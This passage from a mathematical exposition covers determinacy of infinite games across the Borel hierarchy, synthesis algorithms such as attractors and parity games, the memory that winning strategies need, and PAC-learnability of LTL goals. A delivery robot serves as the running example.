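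The uncomputable strategy is for a goal in Δ⁰₃, the class that contains all omega-regular goals. Büchi and Landweber showed that, for omega-regular goals, an algorithm can find the winner and a winning strategy with finite memory. So we can't tell from a goal's Borel level whether anyone can compute a winning strategy for it.

### Higher levels need stronger axioms

A set's level in the Borel hierarchy does affect what it takes to prove determinacy. In the simplified game, a move can contain a whole set of positions, so the new set of moves is about as large as the power set (the set of all subsets) of the old one. Martin's proof repeats this step infinitely often to handle a countable union, and does so again at every level of the hierarchy. In 1971, four years before that proof, Harvey Friedman showed that any proof of Borel determinacy has to iterate the power set through the countable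 ordinals. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, allows this, but many weaker systems don't.

One of those weaker systems is second-order arithmetic, which deals only with whole numbers and sets of them. We can use it to reason about any particular history or strategy by encoding it as a set of whole numbers, but it has no object that contains all histories. It proves determinacy for Σ⁰₃ goals. *The Limits of Determinacy in Higher-Order Arithmetic* (Aguilera and Kouptchinsky, 2024) recounts that Friedman showed it can't prove determinacy for all Σ⁰₅ goals, and that Martin later showed the same for Σ⁰₄.

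Antonio Montalbán and Richard Shore then located the limit between those two levels. For each fixed n, second-order arithmetic proves determinacy for goals built from Σ⁰₃ goals by n nested differences. But larger values of n require stronger axioms, and a proof can use only finitely many axioms, so no single proof covers every n. Above this limit, each level requires roughly one more power set. Σ⁰₄ requires the set of all sets of whole numbers, and Σ⁰₅ requires the power set of that set.

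More complex goals also require stronger axioms at the low levels of the hierarchy. Gitman and Hamkins list results for games in which the moves are whole numbers. Determinacy for open goals is equivalent to an axiom of second-order arithmetic, and determinacy for intersections of an open and a closed goal is equivalent to a stronger one. F-sigma goals need an even stronger axiom.

Higher levels are provably harder in this sense, but that has little bearing on the robot, whose five goals are all at the third level or below. The result for Σ⁰₃ also covers the delivery-rate goal, which is Π⁰₃, once we swap the players, so second-order arithmetic is enough for all five. These results are also about whole classes, and a single goal in a class may be trivial. For example, if G is a goal at the tenth level that doesn't depend on the first step, then the goal "charge at the first step, or achieve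 G" is also at the tenth level, but the robot can guarantee it by charging at the first step.

### Games without a winner

Some goals leave both players without a winning strategy, if we accept the axiom of choice. Suppose each move is 0 or 1. There are as many strategies as there are infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, and every strategy is consistent with that many histories, because it leaves the opponent's moves free. The axiom of choice lets us arrange all of Eve's and Adam's strategies in a transfinite list in which every strategy has fewer predecessors than there are histories. We then go through the list:

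- For each of Eve's strategies, pick a history that is consistent with it and hasn't been picked yet, and make it a failure.
- For each of Adam's strategies, pick a history in the same way and make it a success.

We can always pick a new history, because we have picked fewer histories so far than the current strategy allows. Histories that we never pick can count as failures. Each of Eve's strategies then allows a failure and each of Adam's allows a success, so neither player can guarantee the outcome. Nobody could give a robot this goal, though, because it depends on a list of strategies that exists by the axiom of choice, which doesn't tell us what the list is.

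The analytic goals lie between this goal and the Borel goals. A goal is analytic if there is a Borel condition on pairs of infinite sequences such that a history h succeeds exactly when the pair (h, y) satisfies the condition for some y. Nondeterministic automata produce goals of this kind, with y as the accepting run. *Independence Phenomena in Mathematics* (Müller, 2024) reviews what is known about the determinacy of analytic goals. Martin proved in 1970 that they are all determined if there is a measurable cardinal, a kind of infinite number so large that ZFC can't prove it exists. A few years later, Leo Harrington showed that some assumption of this sort is necessary. Analytic determinacy holds exactly when an object called x♯ ("x sharp") exists for every infinite sequence x of whole numbers, which ZFC can't prove either.

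Even when a small machine specifies the goal, ZFC may not settle whether one side can guarantee the outcome. In *The Determinacy of Context-Free Games* (2013), Finkel proved that determinacy for goals given by nondeterministic one-counter automata is equivalent to determinacy for all analytic goals with a computable description. Finkel's work on 2-tape automata includes a one-counter automaton whose game the first player wins in some models of ZFC, while in others neither player has a winning strategy.

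### Simultaneous moves and chance

The robot doesn't have perfect information if it and a cleaning cart choose corridors at the same moment. Vervoort's *Blackwell Games* (1996) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors. Every fixed choice loses to some reply, so neither player has a winning strategy in the earlier sense. But a player who chooses each option with probability 1/3 has even odds against any opponent.

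In each round of a Blackwell game, named after David Blackwell, both players move at the same time and then see each other's move. Their strategies may be random. For these games, having a value takes the place of being determined. The game has value v if, for every ε > 0, Eve has a strategy that succeeds with probability at least v − ε whatever Adam does, and Adam has one that keeps her probability of success to at most v + ε whatever she does.

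We can't drop the ε, even for open goals. Suppose the robot has to cross a corridor that the cart can block only once. At each step the robot either waits or crosses. If it crosses while the cart is blocking, it breaks down permanently. If it waits while the cart is blocking, the corridor is clear from then on. A robot that crosses with probability ε at each step succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, and ε can be arbitrarily small, so the value is 1. But no strategy succeeds with probability 1 against every cart. The robot must have a positive probability of crossing at some step, or it would never get across when the cart doesn't block, and a cart that blocks at that step makes it fail with positive probability.

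*Absorbing Blackwell Games* (2022) reports that Blackwell proved in 1969 that these games have a value if the goal is G-delta and each player has finitely many moves. Vervoort extended this to countable unions of G-delta goals, and Martin proved it for all Borel goals in 1998. Martin's result also covers bounded, Borel-measurable scores. According to *Repeated Games with Tail-Measurable Payoffs* (2022), Martin reduced the problem to games with alternating moves, where the 1975 theorem applies.

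The same framework can model chance events. To model a door that jams half the time, let both players secretly choose 0 or 1, and let the door jam if the choices match. Either player can make the odds even by choosing at random, so neither can bias the door against the other's will.

The number of available moves matters more here than the level of the goal. *Regularity of the minmax value and equilibria in multiplayer Blackwell games* (2022) describes a game due to Abraham Wald in which each player names a whole number once, and the first player wins if their number is at least as large as the other's. The goal is clopen because one round decides the game. However one player randomizes, the other can name a number that is almost certain to be larger. The first player therefore can't guarantee any positive probability of winning, and the second can't keep the first player's probability below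 any number less than 1. So the game has no value, even though its goal is at the lowest level. When only finitely many moves are available, every game with a Borel goal has a value.

### Goals that may have no probability

In a Markov decision process, a policy has a value only if the goal has a probability. Every Borel goal does, but Hanson (2025), in *Any function I can actually write down is measurable, right?*, shows that a fairly explicit formula can go beyond what ZFC settles. Hanson proves that there is a polynomial p of degree 7, with integer coefficients, for which ZFC can't decide whether this function is measurable:

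f(x) = inf_y sup_z inf_n sup_k p(x, y, z, n, k)

Here y and z range over the real numbers, n over the whole numbers, and k over lists of 70 whole numbers. Because the function takes only the values 0 and 1, each inf acts like "for every" and each sup like "there is".

If we add Gödel's axiom that all sets are constructible to ZFC, f equals 1 exactly on a Vitali set, which contains one number between 0 and 1 from each family of numbers that differ by a rational number. Shifting this set by every rational number between −1 and 1 gives infinitely many copies that don't overlap, cover the interval from 0 to 1, and stay between −1 and 2. If the set had a length, every copy would have the same length, so their total length would be either zero or infinite. But the total has to be between 1 and 3, so the set has no length and f is not measurable. In other models of ZFC, f is measurable.

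We can turn this into a goal by having the robot log a fair coin flip at every step and reading the flips as the binary digits of a number x. The goal f(x) = 1 has a probability exactly when f is measurable, so ZFC doesn't settle whether this robot has a probability of success. Hanson hasn't written out the polynomial, but conjectures that something like f would fill "a relatively short book".

### Whether anyone writes such goals

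One objection is that nobody gives an agent goals like these. Every LTL formula defines a goal in Δ⁰₃, so the goal has a probability of being met in any Markov decision process, and one side can guarantee the outcome in any game with perfect information. Finkel's automata encode arbitrary computations, and nobody designed them to describe a task. Hanson explains why working mathematicians rarely meet functions like f. The formula for f mixes quantifiers over real numbers with quantifiers over whole numbers, and if all the variables ranged over the reals, every function of this form would be Borel. Hanson adds that sufficiently strong large-cardinal axioms would imply that f is measurable too.

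But even an ordinary-looking goal can fail to be Borel. Suppose the robot also answers requests, and each answer may prompt any number of follow-up requests at any later time. Its owner might want no chain of follow-ups to go on forever. This condition quantifies over infinite sequences of requests, and a standard theorem about trees without infinite branches implies that it isn't Borel. It is the complement of an analytic goal, and ZFC doesn't prove that one side has a winning strategy in every game with a goal of this complexity.

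In this case the consequences are mild. If clients can always send another follow-up, Adam wins by having them do so. The goal also has a success probability in every Markov decision process, because all analytic sets are measurable, a theorem of Nikolai Lusin that Hanson cites. If the office accepts at most ten follow-ups per request, an endless chain exists only when some request has infinitely many direct and indirect follow-ups. The goal then requires that, for every request, its follow-ups eventually stop arriving. This is a Π⁰₃ condition, at the same level as the delivery-rate goal.

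## Computing a winning strategy and the memory it needs

A determinacy theorem guarantees that one side has a winning strategy, but someone building a robot also needs to find that strategy. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked whether an algorithm could do this for circuits. The circuit reads one input bit and writes one output bit at every step, forever, and a formula specifies which pairs of input and output sequences are acceptable. Given any such formula, the algorithm should either build a circuit that satisfies it for all inputs or show that none exists. In game terms, the inputs are Adam's moves, the outputs are Eve's, and the circuit is a winning strategy for Eve that uses finite memory.

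J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved Church's problem in 1969 for all omega-regular goals. A modern version of their method has three steps:

1. Translate the formula into a deterministic Muller automaton, whose verdict depends on which states it visits infinitely often.
2. Combine the automaton with the graph of the game, so that each vertex of the new graph records both the old vertex and the automaton's current state. The goal is now a condition on which vertices the play visits infinitely often.
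3. Solve the game on the new graph.

The robot can carry out the resulting strategy by running the automaton as it acts, so it needs only a fixed amount of memory. According to *The memory of ω-regular and BC(Σ₂⁰) objectives*, Gurevich and Harrington later showed that finite memory is also enough on infinite graphs.

The total computation needed to find a winning strategy depends on the size of the automaton and on how long the game takes to solve. A goal's level mainly affects the solving time.

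### Working backwards from the target

Suppose the robot has to reach a desk T on this graph:

- At A, the robot moves to B or C.
- At B, the building moves the robot to T or A.
- At C, the building moves the robot to T or D.
- At D, the robot moves to T or C.

The algorithm computes the attractor of T, the set of vertices from which the robot can reach T whatever moves the building makes. It starts with T alone. In each round it adds every robot vertex that has at least one move into the set, and every building vertex whose moves all lead into the set.

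In round 1 it adds D, because the robot can go straight from D to T. It can't add B or C in this round, because the building can move from B to A and from C to D, and neither A nor D was in the set when the round began. In round 2 it adds C, because both moves from C now lead into the set. In round 3 it adds A, because the robot can move from A to C. In round 4 it adds B, because both moves from B, to T and A, now lead into the set.

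The robot can therefore guarantee delivery from every vertex, but it must choose C at A. If it chooses B, the building can send it back to A, and this can go on forever, even though both A and B are winning positions. C joined the set before A did, so moving there makes progress. For the same reason, the robot must choose T at D. The round numbers serve the same purpose as the ranks in the determinacy proof for open goals, except that they also count the building's moves.

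The algorithm takes time proportional to the number of edges. For each building vertex, it keeps a count of the moves that don't yet lead into the set, so it processes each edge only once. The same bound holds for "Never enter the stairwell", because we can compute the building's attractor of the stairwell and have the robot stay outside it.

### Infinitely often, and the parity condition

Now suppose that T is a charger and the robot must visit it infinitely often. After each visit, the building can send the robot back to A or lock it in a storeroom E permanently. The robot can still force a first visit to T from every vertex except E. But the building wins at E, so it also wins at T, where it can move to E. It then wins at B and C, where it can move to T, and finally at A and D, where all the robot's moves lead to vertices that the building wins. So the robot can't guarantee the recharging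 goal from any vertex.

The general algorithm repeats this calculation:

- Compute the vertices from which the robot can force a visit to a charger. From all other vertices, the building can keep it away from chargers forever.
- Remove those other vertices, along with every vertex from which the building can force the robot into them.
- Start again on what remains, because the removal may have taken away chargers or routes to them.

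When there is nothing left to remove, the robot wins from all remaining vertices, since it can force visits to chargers again and again without leaving the region. Each round removes at least one vertex, so the algorithm takes time of order nm on a graph with n vertices and m edges. Krishnendu Chatterjee and Monika Henzinger later reduced this to order n². The goal of docking for good takes the same time to solve, because we can swap the players and let the building try to get the robot undocked infinitely often.

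Solving a parity goal, in which the highest number that occurs infinitely often must be even, requires nesting these calculations more deeply. Suppose the highest number d on the graph is even. Wiesław Zielonka's algorithm sets aside the robot's attractor of the vertices numbered d and solves the game on the rest, which has fewer different numbers. If the robot wins everywhere on the rest, it wins everywhere on the whole graph. This is because the play either enters the attractor infinitely often, in which case the robot can make d occur each time, or eventually stays in the rest, where the robot already has a winning strategy.

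If the building wins from some vertices in the rest of the graph, it also wins from them on the whole graph, because the robot has no move from there into the attractor. The algorithm removes these vertices and any from which the building can force play into them, then starts again. If d is odd, the players swap roles. With d different numbers, the algorithm can take time of order nᵈ or more.

In 2017, Cristian Calude and four colleagues found a much faster, quasi-polynomial algorithm, whose exponent grows only like the logarithm of d. There was good reason to hope for a polynomial one, because parity games lie in NP ∩ coNP, as *Lasso Games* (2026) notes. This means that whichever player wins, there is a short proof that we can check quickly. The winner's positional strategy is such a proof, because once we fix it, we only have to look for cycles that the other player would win. *Attractors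 Is All You Need* (2025) announced a polynomial algorithm, but the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) still listed a quasi-polynomial one among its new results in October 2026.

A more general result from November 2026 settles the question. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. In these games two opponents take turns, chance may make some of the moves, and the result is a score. We can reduce parity games to them by replacing each number p with a reward of (−n)ᵖ. A cycle that doesn't repeat a vertex has at most n vertices, so its highest number outweighs all the others together, and its average reward is positive exactly when that number is even. The robot then tries to get a positive average reward in a stochastic game where chance makes no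 moves, so parity games have a polynomial-time algorithm too.

| Goal, as a condition on vertices | Method | Time for n vertices and m edges |
|---|---|---|
| Open or closed | One attractor | m |
| Highest number that occurs at all is even (weak parity) | One attractor for each number | Polynomial |
| Recharge infinitely often, or dock for good | Repeated attractors | n² |
| Parity | Nested attractors, or a stochastic game | Polynomial, by the 2026 result |

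Weak parity goals are finite combinations of open and closed goals, so the rows are in order of level. The best known times rise with the level but remain polynomial.

Other goals in the same class as parity goals are much harder. Suppose the robot serves k floors and must deliver infinitely often to every floor for which parcels arrive infinitely often. Computer scientists call this a Streett goal, and *Solving Streett and Emerson-Lei Games with Universal Trees* (2026) is about algorithms for it. Like a parity goal, it is a finite combination of G-delta goals and their complements. But deciding whether the robot can guarantee a Streett goal is coNP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm would imply that P = NP.

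### A higher goal that is easier

Suppose the robot has k errands, each of which it can do at any of several places. Doing every errand at least once is an open goal. Doing every errand infinitely often is a G-delta goal, one level higher. Nathanaël Fijalkow and Florian Horn proved that deciding whether the robot can guarantee the open goal is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder than coNP-complete. Deciding whether it can guarantee the G-delta goal takes only polynomial time.

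The open goal is hard because a single trip through the graph can encode a logic puzzle. The robot and the building take turns setting variables to true or false, and each choice sends the robot through a different room. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₅ is true". Each clause is an errand that the robot can do in any of the three matching rooms, so the robot finishes every errand exactly when the choices make every clause true. Deciding who wins this puzzle is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

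If the robot must do the errands infinitely often, it goes round the graph repeatedly and can set x₁ to true on one trip and false on the next, so the trips no longer have to form one consistent solution. It can also take the errands one at a time and remember only which is next. The recharging algorithm therefore solves the game on k linked copies of the graph.

The two goals also need different amounts of memory. For the open goal with k errands, the robot may need to remember which errands it has done, which takes up to 2ᵏ − 1 memory states. For the G-delta goal, k states are enough. With 20 errands, that is 1,048,575 states compared with 20.

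This is a counterexample to the claim that a higher level makes a goal harder. The graphs and errands are the same, and the only change is that each errand must be done infinitely often instead of at least once.

### The cost of the written formula

The first step of the Büchi–Landweber method, translating the formula into an automaton, usually takes far more computation than solving the game. An LTL formula of length ℓ may need a nondeterministic automaton with about 2^ℓ states, and making that automaton deterministic can make the number of states doubly exponential in ℓ. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that no algorithm can avoid the double exponential in general.

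De Giacomo and Vardi proved that synthesis from LTLf formulas, which describe finite sequences, is also doubly exponential. This holds even when the robot only has to produce some partial history that satisfies the formula. The goal is then open, and the game needs just one attractor.

The following task shows why a deterministic automaton can need so many states. A clerk reads out a series of ten-bit door codes, then names one more code, and the robot has to say whether it was in the series. A formula can express this by comparing the codes bit by bit, so its length grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. There are 1,024 possible codes, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets of codes, a number with 309 digits. Any two of these sets differ in at least one code, and if the clerk names that code, the right answer depends on which set was read out. A deterministic automaton therefore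 needs a separate state for every set, even though the robot's answer decides whether the specification is met.

The number of states can be misleading, though, because the strategy is enormous only if we write it out as an automaton. A program with a few lines of code and 1,024 bits of memory can play this game perfectly.

LTLf synthesis tends to be easier in practice because automata for finite sequences are much simpler to make deterministic than automata for infinite ones. LTLf+, which applies LTLf formulas to the partial histories of an infinite history, keeps this advantage. It covers every goal that LTL can express, and its synthesis problem is still doubly exponential.

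A related language, PPLTL+, can express exactly the same goals, but its formulas describe partial histories backwards from the latest step. Synthesis from PPLTL+ takes only singly exponential time. Each goal also has the same level in both languages, so the exponential difference comes entirely from the notation. Translating LTL into PPLTL+ can't always be fast, because LTL synthesis would then take less time than its proven minimum.

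Engineers often avoid the second exponential by using a restricted form of specification called GR(1), for "generalised reactivity of rank 1". It has the form "if each of these assumptions about the environment holds infinitely often, then each of these guarantees holds infinitely often". For example, if the lift works infinitely often and the doors open infinitely often, the robot must deliver and recharge infinitely often. This goal is the union of an F-sigma goal (some assumption eventually fails for good) and a G-delta goal, so in general it is above both levels. Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar showed in 2006 that synthesis takes time of order N³, where N is the number of states in the game graph. N can be exponential in the number of variables, so large designs still take a lot of computation. The robot can also meet such a goal by stopping the lift from working, and a better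 algorithm would not prevent this.

Synthesising a strategy for an open LTLf goal can therefore take far more computation than synthesising one for a GR(1) goal above the second level. If we measure computation relative to the size of the written specification, the specification's language and form matter much more than the goal's level.

### Low-level goals that need memory

The memory of a goal is the smallest number k such that whenever Eve can win a game with that goal, she can win it with k memory states. A goal is positional if k is 1. Eve can always see the current vertex, so memory counts only what else she has to remember.

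Some very simple goals need memory. Suppose the robot stays in one room and must beep at the first step and be silent at the second. This goal has a horizon of two steps, but a positional strategy fails because it does the same thing at both. The open goal of visiting both the kitchen and the office from a hallway between them also needs memory, because a robot that always makes the same choice in the hallway never visits the other room.

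*Positional ω-regular languages* (Casares and Ohlmann, 2026) also requires one positional strategy to work from every starting vertex that Eve can win from. Suppose a robot moves back and forth between a kitchen and an office, either beeping or staying silent at each step. If it starts in the kitchen, it can win by beeping in the kitchen and staying silent in the office. If it starts in the office, it can win by doing the reverse. Both strategies are positional, but no single positional strategy wins from both rooms.

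A closed goal can even need infinite memory. Suppose the clerk knocks some number of times and stops, and the robot must then knock the same number of times. The robot also succeeds if the clerk never stops. Every failure is certain after finitely many steps, so the goal is closed. The game has only two important vertices, one for the clerk's turn and one for the robot's. But a robot with k memory states can't tell all the numbers from 0 to k apart, so it will knock the wrong number of times for at least one of them.

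Colcombet, Fijalkow and Horn determined the memory of a closed goal exactly. Each partial history has a set of continuations that would still succeed. If one partial history's set contains another's, the robot can treat the first history like the second and still succeed. It only has to distinguish two partial histories when neither set contains the other. The memory of the goal is the size of the largest group of partial histories in which every pair has to be distinguished.

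The goal "never enter the stairwell" has only two such sets. Before a failure, the set contains the continuations that avoid the stairwell, and after one, it is empty. The first set contains the second, so the goal is positional. In the knocking game, each number of knocks requires a different reply, so none of the sets contains another and a winning strategy needs infinite memory.

### A third-level goal that needs none

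Suppose the robot gains credits when it delivers and loses them when it charges, and the goal is for its balance to tend to infinity. Casares and colleagues proved in *A positional Π⁰₃-complete objective* that this goal is Π⁰₃-complete but positional, even on infinite graphs.

The goal is Π⁰₃-complete. It is in Π⁰₃ because it requires that for every n there is a time j such that the balance is at least n at every later time. The proof of hardness starts from the same standard complete set as the proof for delivery rates, the set of sequences c₀, c₁, c₂, … in which no number occurs infinitely often. The translator writes the differences c₁ − c₀, c₂ − c₁ and so on, so the first k differences add up to cₖ − c₀. If every number occurs finitely often, then cₖ eventually stays above any bound, and the total tends to infinity. If some number d occurs infinitely often, the total returns to d − c₀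 infinitely often and so does not tend to infinity.

The positional half starts from a winning strategy that may remember everything, and attaches a label to each partial history it can produce. A label is a finite list of ordinals. Its length serves as a cautious estimate of the balance. When a step changes the balance by w, the labels must obey this rule:

- The length of the list changes by w or by less than w.
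- If it changes by exactly w, the new list must come earlier in dictionary order than the old one, with a beginning of a list counting as earlier than the whole list.

Any infinite play whose labels obey the rule is a success. Suppose first that the length changes by less than w infinitely often. Each time this happens, the balance minus the estimate rises by at least one credit. The estimate can't go below zero, so the balance tends to infinity.

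Otherwise, from some time on, the length follows the balance exactly and the lists keep moving earlier in dictionary order. If the length didn't tend to infinity, some length would occur infinitely often. The lists of that length would then descend forever, which is impossible for lists of ordinals when the lists all have the same length. The length therefore tends to infinity, and so does the balance.

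Next, we find such labels for a winning strategy. There must be a partial history after which the balance never returns to its current value or below. Otherwise, we could keep extending the play to a point with an equal or lower balance, and the resulting infinite history would fail the goal. We count the balance from that point on. When the balance is s, the list has entries numbered 0 to s, and entry k measures how many more times the balance can be k or less, including now.

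Because the balance tends to infinity, this number is finite on every continuation. There may be no single finite bound for all continuations, so the entry has to be an ordinal, as in the determinacy proof for open goals. If the next step raises the balance or leaves it unchanged, one fewer visit to "s or less" remains, so entry s falls while the earlier entries don't rise. If the balance drops, the new list is shorter and none of its entries rises. In both cases the new list comes earlier in dictionary order, as the rule requires.

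Finally, the robot may reach the same vertex through many partial histories with different labels. It picks the one with the smallest label, comparing lengths first and then dictionary order, and makes the original strategy's move after that history. Reaching a smaller label than expected never breaks the rule, so every resulting play obeys it and succeeds. The choice depends only on the vertex, so the new strategy is positional. The labels cover only the part of the game after the chosen partial history, but a general lemma by Ohlmann extends the result to the whole game, since the first few steps don't affect whether a balance tends to infinity.

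The standard complete set used in the first half of the proof is not positional. Suppose the robot stands at a single vertex and names any whole number it likes at each step, and the goal is that every number occurs only finitely often. The robot wins by counting 0, 1, 2 and so on, but with a positional strategy it names the same number forever and loses. It also loses with any finite memory, because it then names only finitely many different numbers, and at least one of them must occur infinitely often.

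Both goals are complete for Π⁰₃, so each reduces to the other by a continuous translation. They have the same topological complexity even in rankings much finer than the Borel hierarchy, yet one needs no memory and the other needs infinite memory. Together with the knocking game, they show that no general rule can derive a goal's memory requirement from its level.

### Where level and memory do go together

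*Infinite lexicographic products of positional objectives* gives positional goals that are complete for Σ⁰₃ and for infinitely many levels of the difference hierarchy. One of the Σ⁰₃ goals requires some number to occur infinitely often, and is the complement of the counting goal above. Casares and colleagues leave open whether every level of the Borel hierarchy has a complete positional goal.

The level matters more when neither player can use memory. Colcombet and Damian Niwiński proved that if a goal doesn't depend on any finite beginning of the history, and both players can always play it positionally on finite and infinite graphs, then it can be rewritten as a parity goal. Casares and Ohlmann extended this characterisation to all goals. Every goal that both players can always play positionally on these graphs is therefore omega-regular and lies in Δ⁰₃.

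The memory a player needs can depend on whether the labels are on the vertices or on the moves. One example is the goal that the lowest number to occur infinitely often is even, where the labels can be any whole numbers. This goal is complete for Σ⁰₃. Erich Grädel and Igor Walukiewicz showed that both players can play it positionally if the numbers are on the vertices. If the numbers are on the moves, the opponent may have to choose moves with larger and larger numbers from the same vertex, which takes memory.

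The delivery-rate goal also needs more memory at the higher level, but only on infinite graphs. On finite graphs, "at least one delivery per hundred steps" and "more than one delivery per hundred steps" are both positional. Ohlmann and Skrzypczak (2023) proved in *Positionality in Σ⁰₂ and a Completeness Result* that the "more than" version, which is Σ⁰₂, is also positional on infinite graphs. The "at least" version, which is Π⁰₃, is not positional on infinite graphs.

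Suppose that at the start of each shift the robot chooses a whole number m, makes one delivery in each of the next m blocks of a hundred steps, and then loses one step to paperwork. If it always chooses the same m, its rate is m deliveries per 100m + 1 steps, which is slightly below the required 1/100. If it chooses a larger m each shift, paperwork takes up a shrinking share of the time and the long-run average is exactly 1/100, but the robot has to remember how large m has become. The example needs infinitely many choices of m. In a building with finitely many states, the robot can meet the "at least" goal exactly when it can keep its shortfall of deliveries below some fixed bound. Keeping the shortfall bounded is an F-sigma goal, so the extra level makes no difference in such a building.

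### Calculating how much memory a goal needs

Omega-regular goals only ever need finite memory, but until recently nobody knew how to calculate how much. Eryk Kopczyński found an algorithm that decides whether a goal is positional on finite graphs, provided the goal doesn't depend on finite beginnings. Its running time is of order n to the power of a multiple of n², where n is the size of a deterministic parity automaton for the goal. If the multiple is 1, that is 10¹⁰⁰ for an automaton with ten states. Casares and Ohlmann found a polynomial-time algorithm that works for all omega-regular goals, and for infinite graphs as well.

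In *The memory of ω-regular and BC(Σ₂⁰) objectives*, the same two researchers then extended the method from positional goals to goals that need any amount of memory. They prove that the memory of an omega-regular goal is the same on finite and infinite graphs, and that computing it from a parity automaton is in NP. Before that, no algorithm was known even for open omega-regular goals. They also show that if two goals have memory k₁ and k₂, and at least one doesn't depend on finite beginnings, achieving at least one of them takes at most k₁ × k₂ memory states.

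Restricting the goals to low levels doesn't necessarily make this calculation easier. In one variant, the robot can update its memory only from the labels it sees, without knowing which edge of the graph produced them. Computing this kind of memory is also in NP for omega-regular goals in general, and is already NP-complete for open goals and for closed ones.

### A conjecture about Borel conditions

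Goals that aren't omega-regular can require infinite memory. In the knocking game, for example, the robot has to remember the number of knocks because the graph doesn't record it. *Automata for MSO over Infinite Trees with Quantification over Borel Sets* (Bojańczyk, Casares and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which the graph records much more. At each step the play turns left or right in an infinite binary tree, and the position includes the whole sequence of turns so far and one of finitely many states. The winning condition uses "and", "or" and "not" to combine statements that a particular state occurs infinitely often with statements that the infinite sequence of turns belongs to a particular Borel set.

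They conjecture that one of the players always has a winning strategy with finite memory, and that we can compute a bound on that memory from the number of states alone. The bound would then not depend on the level of the Borel sets in the Borel hierarchy.

Two special cases of the conjecture follow from older theorems. The case where the condition refers only to states follows from results of Büchi, Landweber, Gurevich and Harrington. If there is only one state, exactly one path leads to each position, so every strategy is positional and Martin's theorem proves the conjecture. Bojańczyk and colleagues also prove the case where the condition refers only to the Borel sets, for any number of states.

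They also consider a version in which numbers replace the statements about states, as in a parity goal. Two memory states are always enough when there are two numbers, but with three numbers, the memory needed grows without limit as the number of states increases.

The conjecture would have two consequences for formulas about the infinite binary tree that can quantify over Borel sets of branches, where a branch is an infinite sequence of turns. First, an algorithm could decide which of these formulas are true, as Saharon Shelah conjectured. Second, exactly the same formulas would be true if they could quantify only over finite combinations of F-sigma sets instead of all Borel sets. Bojańczyk and colleagues acknowledge that this second consequence could count as evidence against the conjecture, because one might expect higher Borel sets to make some difference. But Manthe has proved that they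 make none in a related setting, where the formulas are about the branches alone.

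## Learning to satisfy a goal by trial and error

Synthesis algorithms start from a complete graph of the game. A robot in an unfamiliar building has no such graph, so it has to learn by trial and error where the corridors lead and how often the doors jam. The building is a Markov decision process that the robot can sample and reset, but whose transition probabilities it doesn't know.

### What counts as learnable

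A learner collects N samples, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, and then outputs a policy. The user chooses two tolerances, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's chance of meeting the goal should be within ε of the best achievable chance. The tolerance δ allows for an unlucky set of samples, and ε allows for the small estimation errors that remain even when the samples are typical.

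A goal is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if one learner can do this in every finite environment, using a number of samples that we can bound before learning starts. The bound may depend on the goal, on ε and δ, and on the numbers of states and actions. It can't depend on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them. In their work on LTL objectives, Yang and colleagues also require the bound to be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

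Their main theorem is that an LTL goal is PAC-learnable exactly when it has a finite horizon. Goals without a finite horizon are not PAC-learnable even if the learner can sample any action in any state without first reaching that state.

### Two buildings that look the same

Suppose the robot stands in a lobby with two lift buttons, left and right, and has to press one of them at every step. Most presses do nothing. In building 1, each press of the left button has probability p of calling a lift that takes the robot to the recipient's floor, and each press of the right button has probability p of calling a lift that takes it to a locked basement. In building 2, the buttons are swapped. Neither lift ever comes back. The goal is to reach the recipient eventually.

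Always pressing left succeeds with probability one in building 1, however small p is, because a lift eventually comes. In building 2 the same policy fails with probability one. The learner doesn't know which building it is in, and Yang and colleagues derive their bound from three facts:

- No policy is good in both buildings. Whichever press finally brings a lift, it leads to the recipient in exactly one of them. A policy's success probabilities in the two buildings therefore add up to 1, so for ε below 1/2 it can be within ε of optimal in only one.
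- Samples without a lift are equally likely in both buildings. If the learner has seen no lift, its chance of outputting a good policy is at most 1/2 in at least one building.
- The probability of seeing no lift in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ.

In one of the buildings, then, the learner fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. This has to be no more than δ, so (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ 2δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − p), which is negative, gives

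N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.05, the bound is 230 samples at p = 0.01 and about 23,000 at p = 0.0001. Both buildings always have three states and two actions, so any number of samples chosen from the environment's size alone will be too few when p is small enough. The bound also doesn't depend on ε, so it is the same whether the learner must reach a 51% or a 99% chance of delivery.

The bound is exact in this example. If p = 0.01 and a learner presses 230 times, then guesses if no lift has come, it is wrong with probability ½ × 0.99²³⁰, or about 0.0496.

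A deadline removes the problem. Suppose the robot has only 100 presses to catch a lift, and p is 0.0001. Even the best policy then succeeds slightly less than 1% of the time, so a learner allowed an error of ε = 0.01 can choose either button. Without a deadline, the robot can wait for the rare lift, so its success depends on which lift that is.

### The same lobby for every other goal

The closed goal "never enter the basement" fails in the same two buildings, because the robot must press a button. For other LTL goals, Yang and colleagues relabel the lobby and the two floors. If the goal is to recharge infinitely often, the robot charges at every step in the lobby, and one lift leads to a floor with a charger and the other to a floor without one. The robot now meets the goal only if it reaches the floor with a charger, so the same bound applies.

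In general, if a goal isn't open, they look for a successful history that ends in a loop and that one fixed detour would turn into a failure after any number of rounds. The lobby repeats the loop, one lift leads to a floor where the loop continues, and the other leads to the detour. If a goal isn't closed, they use a failing history that one fixed detour would turn into a success after any number of rounds. A goal that is both open and closed has a finite horizon, so every LTL goal without a finite horizon has at least one of these histories.

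They exist because a finite automaton recognises the goal. If no successful loop of the automaton leads to a failing one, then success is certain once a history reaches a successful loop. Every successful history reaches one, so the goal is open. The proof uses no property of LTL goals except that finite automata recognise them, so it covers all omega-regular goals. Around the same time, Alur and colleagues proved the weaker result that at least one safety goal isn't PAC-learnable.

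We can treat the delivery-rate goal in the same way, although no finite automaton recognises it. Let one lift lead to a floor where the robot delivers at every step and the other to a floor without parcels. Time spent in the lobby doesn't affect the long-run average, so the robot again has to catch the right lift.

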